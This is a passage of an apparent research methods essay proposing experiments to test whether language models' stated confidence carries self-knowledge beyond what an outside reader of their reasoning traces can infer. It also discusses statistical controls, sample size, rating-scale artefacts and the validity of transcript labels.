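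The first version keeps the original trace as the baseline. The second keeps the question and answer but replaces the trace with one of equal length from another question, which removes any support for the answer. Out-of-place text might lower confidence by itself, so the study would need a control like the same-confidence swaps in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which also matched the swapped cases on length. Researchers could take half of the replacement traces from confident answers and half from hesitant ones. Neither kind supports the answer, so if the confident ones produce higher confidence, the author model is responding to tone or some other surface cue.

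The third version keeps every fact and step of the original but changes the phrasing, with one copy sounding more assured and another more hesitant. Whoever rewrites the traces shouldn't know which answers are right, and a separate check should confirm that the steps haven't changed.

The fourth version contains a broken step. Garcia used errors that keep the sentence fluent, such as raising a number by one or replacing "plus" with "minus". The trace should have no final answer line for the author to copy. Garcia also recommends asking the question without a trace, a control that is useful for confidence too. If the model does just as well that way, a broken step may leave its answers unchanged because it never needed the trace. The position of the error should also vary, because errors in the first third of the solution cut accuracy by 77 points in one set of problems without answer lines.

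### The readers

Some readers would see only the question, some only the trace, and some both. Traces often restate the question, so researchers would have to remove the restatement for the trace-only readers. Apart from these omissions, readers should get the same text the model that wrote the trace has when it states its confidence. Moran and Whiting followed this rule in their main comparison, where the classifier received the question and the explanation but not the later attempt at an answer.

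One reader should be the model that wrote the trace, in a fresh session, and another should be a model from a different family that is about as good at both solving the problems and judging answers. To check that they judge about equally well, both should first rate traces by a third model. Each should then rate its own traces and the other's. If each model judges its own answers better than the other model does, a difference in general skill can't explain both results.

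### What each account predicts

| Condition | Shared difficulty | Trace-reading | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the trace | As informative as later confidence | Less informative than later confidence | May beat an equal reader who sees the question |
| Confidence after the answer, compared with after the trace | No change | Little change if the trace already reaches a conclusion | May improve as the author evaluates its answer |
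| Right and wrong attempts at one question | Same confidence | A difference that an equal reader can match | A difference that an equal reader can't fully match |
| Trace of equal length from another question | No change | Changes as the reader's estimate does | Still tracks correctness better than the reader's estimate |
| Reworded trace | No change | A shift only if the cues are in the wording | Little change |
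| Trace with a broken step | No change | Falls with the reader's estimate | May differ from the reader's estimate if the author recognises the answer |
| Reader sees the question only | Matches the author | Does worse than the author | Does worse than the author |
| Reader sees the trace only | Does well only if the trace reveals difficulty | Matches the author if the cues make sense without the question | Does worse than the author |
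| Equal reader sees both | Matches the author | Matches the author | Does worse than the author |

A model that writes "90%" after every answer would show no change in any condition. If training has instead tied confidence to a particular cue, the results will resemble what the account involving that cue predicts.

The edited traces can rule out a pure form of the shared-difficulty account and show which features of the text affect confidence. They can't separate trace-reading from an internal signal without the readers, because the author model also processes an edited trace with its own weights.

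### Does confidence add to the reader's estimate?

The main analysis tests whether the author's stated confidence predicts correctness once the best reader's estimate is known. For example, the reader might rate 200 answers at 80%, while the author states 90% on 100 of them and 70% on the other 100. If 85 of the first hundred and 75 of the second are correct, the author's confidence adds information, because the author was more confident in the group that was correct more often and the reader rated both groups the same. If 80 in each hundred are correct, the author's confidence adds no information.

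The author can add information without being better calibrated than the reader. In the 85-and-75 case, both have a Brier score of 0.16 because the author exaggerates the difference between the groups. Averaging their estimates gives the correct values, 85% for one group and 75% for the other, and lowers the Brier score to 0.1575. Comparing the author's score with the reader's would miss this extra information.

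With many different ratings, researchers can fit

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{1-\Pr(\text{correct})}=\alpha+\beta r+\gamma c$$

where $r$ is the reader's estimate and $c$ the author's confidence, both converted to log odds. If $\gamma$ is zero, the confidence adds nothing. In the 85-and-75 case it is about 0.47, meaning that the log odds of being right rise about half as fast as the author's figures suggest. Researchers should fit the formula on some questions and test it on others.

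Researchers should also repeat the analysis within groups of similar questions, because a correlation across all questions can come entirely from differences between the groups. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* found this with the correlation between confidence and fame.

### When extra information is not self-knowledge

A positive $\gamma$ isn't enough to establish an internal signal. Suppose some of the 200 traces contain a failed check that the reader overlooked and the author noticed. The author's confidence would then add information that anyone could have found in the text.

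Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how common this kind of mistake can be. When researchers control for a variable they have measured imperfectly, part of its effect remains and is wrongly attributed to the variable they are testing. In the paper's simulations, false positives were most frequent with large samples and moderately reliable measures, approaching 100% in some cases. Here the imperfect measure is the reader's estimate of how well the trace supports the answer, so a larger study would be more likely to produce a false claim of self-knowledge unless its design accounts for the measurement error.

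The remedy is to add a second outside reader to the first and compare what it adds with what the author adds. If the second reader also divides the 200 answers into groups with 85 and 75 correct, the author has shown no special knowledge. Averaging several estimates from each reader would also reduce measurement error.

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, ran a related analysis on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They used three predictors of whether an answer was right:

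- how often a list of candidate answers from another model included the correct one, which measures difficulty but requires the answer key
- how closely the text of the trace approached one of the candidates, measured by converting passages into vectors
- the confidence the model stated after the researchers showed it its own trace

Stated confidence added to the other two in only 6 of 18 combinations of question set and models. Some of the 12 negative results may reflect small samples, since one question set, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions. The six positive results don't establish self-knowledge either, because no other model gave a confidence figure for the same traces. After the researchers removed the part of the signal that could be predicted from the questions' difficulty for other models, the combined AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.72, so in at least one combination the remaining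 signal was no better than chance.

### Sample size and reader skill

Two hundred answers are too few for the worked example. Even if the author's confidence contained no information, a gap of 10 points or more between two groups of 100 would arise by chance about one time in 13. Researchers would need about 500 answers that received that rating from the reader to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. A 5-point gap would require about 2,000. Comparing the author with a second reader would require even more, because the difference between their contributions will usually be smaller than either contribution.

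Ten attempts at one question also provide less information than one attempt at each of ten questions, so researchers should resample whole questions, not individual answers, when they calculate margins of error. They should report results separately for questions where the author and reader models differ in correctness, since agreement on the other questions can hide a small advantage.

A weak reader model makes the author model look better than it is. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions. Of those answers, 23.2% were correct. The table shows how often the judges' yes-or-no verdicts were right and how many answers they accepted.

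| Judge | Right verdicts, answer only | Right verdicts, answer and trace | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, answer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% | 36.4% | 58.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Seeing the trace made the Qwen models much worse judges, so the best reader may be one that sees less text. Researchers should use a separate set of questions to choose the reader instead of assuming that more text is better. Qwen3-8B judged its own traces no better than Qwen3-14B judged them. But yes-or-no verdicts mostly measure how readily a judge accepts an answer, and a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 76.8% of the time. Readers in the proposed study should therefore give probabilities instead of verdicts.

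### Closed models

Many commercial models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it. If such a model's confidence adds information to a reader's estimate, that information may come from hidden text the reader could have understood, so a positive result would be ambiguous. A negative result would be more useful. Provided the reader was no more skilled than the model, it would suggest that neither the hidden text nor any private signal had improved the stated confidence much.

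Outsiders can make the comparison fairer by giving the closed model the same text as the reader. They can ask for its confidence in a new session that contains only the visible text, with further reasoning switched off if possible. But this measures how the model judges its visible explanation, not the confidence it states immediately after its full trace. To test that stated confidence, the developer would have to run the readers on the hidden traces or give outside researchers access to them.

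### Artefacts of scale and format

The preference for round numbers can be very strong. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common figures made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses. Gemini wrote "100" on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. If the author in the worked example wrote "90%" on all 200 answers, its stated confidence couldn't add any information, even if its activations separated the two groups. With open-weight models, researchers can partly solve this problem by averaging the possible figures, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

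Changing the confidence scale can improve results or create new problems. Dai and Wang report higher M-ratios on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. However, they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, the method Cacioli warns against, so the improvement is uncertain. On a 3–38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of confidence ratings fell clearly outside the range. The study should use at least two ordinary scales and check that the main result holds on both.

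The response format also affects how often a model expresses certainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B without reasoning on short stories whose evidence either settled a question or left it open. When the evidence left the question open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in ordinary words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it used a scale from 1 to 5. The gap may overstate the effect of using a numerical scale, because only a 5 counted as certain and the model rated "the answer" without giving one first, so it might have been certain that nobody could tell. The prompt should state the exact claim that the model is rating.

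Declined answers need to be analyzed separately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that almost none of them count as correct, so their calibration error is roughly the confidence the model states when declining. If a model writes "I don't know" and adds "95%", the number may be its confidence that it doesn't know the answer, but an ECE pooled across answered and declined questions would treat it as extreme overconfidence.

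Some responses contain no confidence figure that a program can read. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that under one wording of the task, a program could read Mistral-7B-Instruct's confidence in fewer than 5% of responses on three of five datasets. Averaging over all the wordings would have given 60–70% and hidden the failure. Researchers should report the share of readable figures for every condition and check whether the missing ones occur mainly on wrong answers. They also need to check how answers are scored. In the same study, a scorer that read only the first character cut apparent accuracy on science questions by 72–88% when models reasoned first, because their responses began with words such as "Let" instead of an answer letter.

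### Labelling transcripts

Researchers also sort transcripts by the behaviour they seem to show, but one transcript isn't enough to justify the label "calibrated confidence". Reasoning models normally reason and then give a hedged answer, and a model that hedged everything would also compare several candidates and end with "probably Cleisthenes".

Counting hedges doesn't separate the explanations. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test of whether models adjust their uncertainty between controversial and settled topics, scored by counting hedging words and disclaimers. Comparing topics is better than judging single responses, but the two kinds of topic differ in more than the strength of the evidence. A model may have learned to write cautiously about nutrition, for example, regardless of the evidence for a particular claim.

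The label "confidence follows evidence" needs matched cases that differ only in the evidence. Mazzaccara and colleagues' stories are a good template. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. One version rules out the red and white boxes, while the other rules out only the white one. The label would apply to the pair as a whole, and only if the model is more confident in the first version.

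A control label, "reasons, then answers", would apply when both responses in a pair reason before answering. The set should include models that reason at length but hedge equally in both versions, which should get only the control label, and models that answer immediately with suitably different confidence, which should get only the evidence label. Without such cases, the two labels might always occur together, and nobody could tell which one an annotator was applying.

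In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose two requirements for a judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't matter, and change after a small edit that does. They tested seven models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, using edits that human annotators had checked. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. When an edit removed a hedge, the verdict changed 21% of the time. The test used single sentences, but the result is a reason not to trust model judges' confidence labels without testing them this way.

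*Beyond Correctness* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of longer responses by models that handle images and text. The judges' F1 scores were 82–88% for detecting repetition, but 56–63% for contradictions and 42–65% for reasoning done for show. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged.

A classifier can also infer the labels from how researchers produced the text. If every transcript labelled "calibrated" came from a prompt asking for careful confidence, a classifier could learn the style that prompt produces. In one dataset labelled this way, Chen and colleagues found that a classifier using only surface features chose the correct member of 99.6% of pairs. Annotators should therefore label the responses without knowing which prompt or model produced them.

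High agreement between annotators is not sufficient either. If two annotators each apply a label to 90% of transcripts at random, they will agree about 82% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be about zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human preferences between chatbot responses and found that this correction lowered agreement by 33 to 41 points.

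The last check is discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different things not correlate too closely. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed testing it with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares all the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied this test to personality questionnaires that language models had filled in, and required correlations between two measures of the same trait to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

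For transcripts, the traits would be the two labels, and the methods would be human annotators and a model judge. If the judge's evidence label correlates at 0.35 with the human evidence label but at 0.80 with the judge's "reasons, then answers" label, the judge is mostly detecting the form of the response. If the correlations are instead 0.75 and 0.10, the evidence label measures something separate from form, and researchers can use it to compare models.
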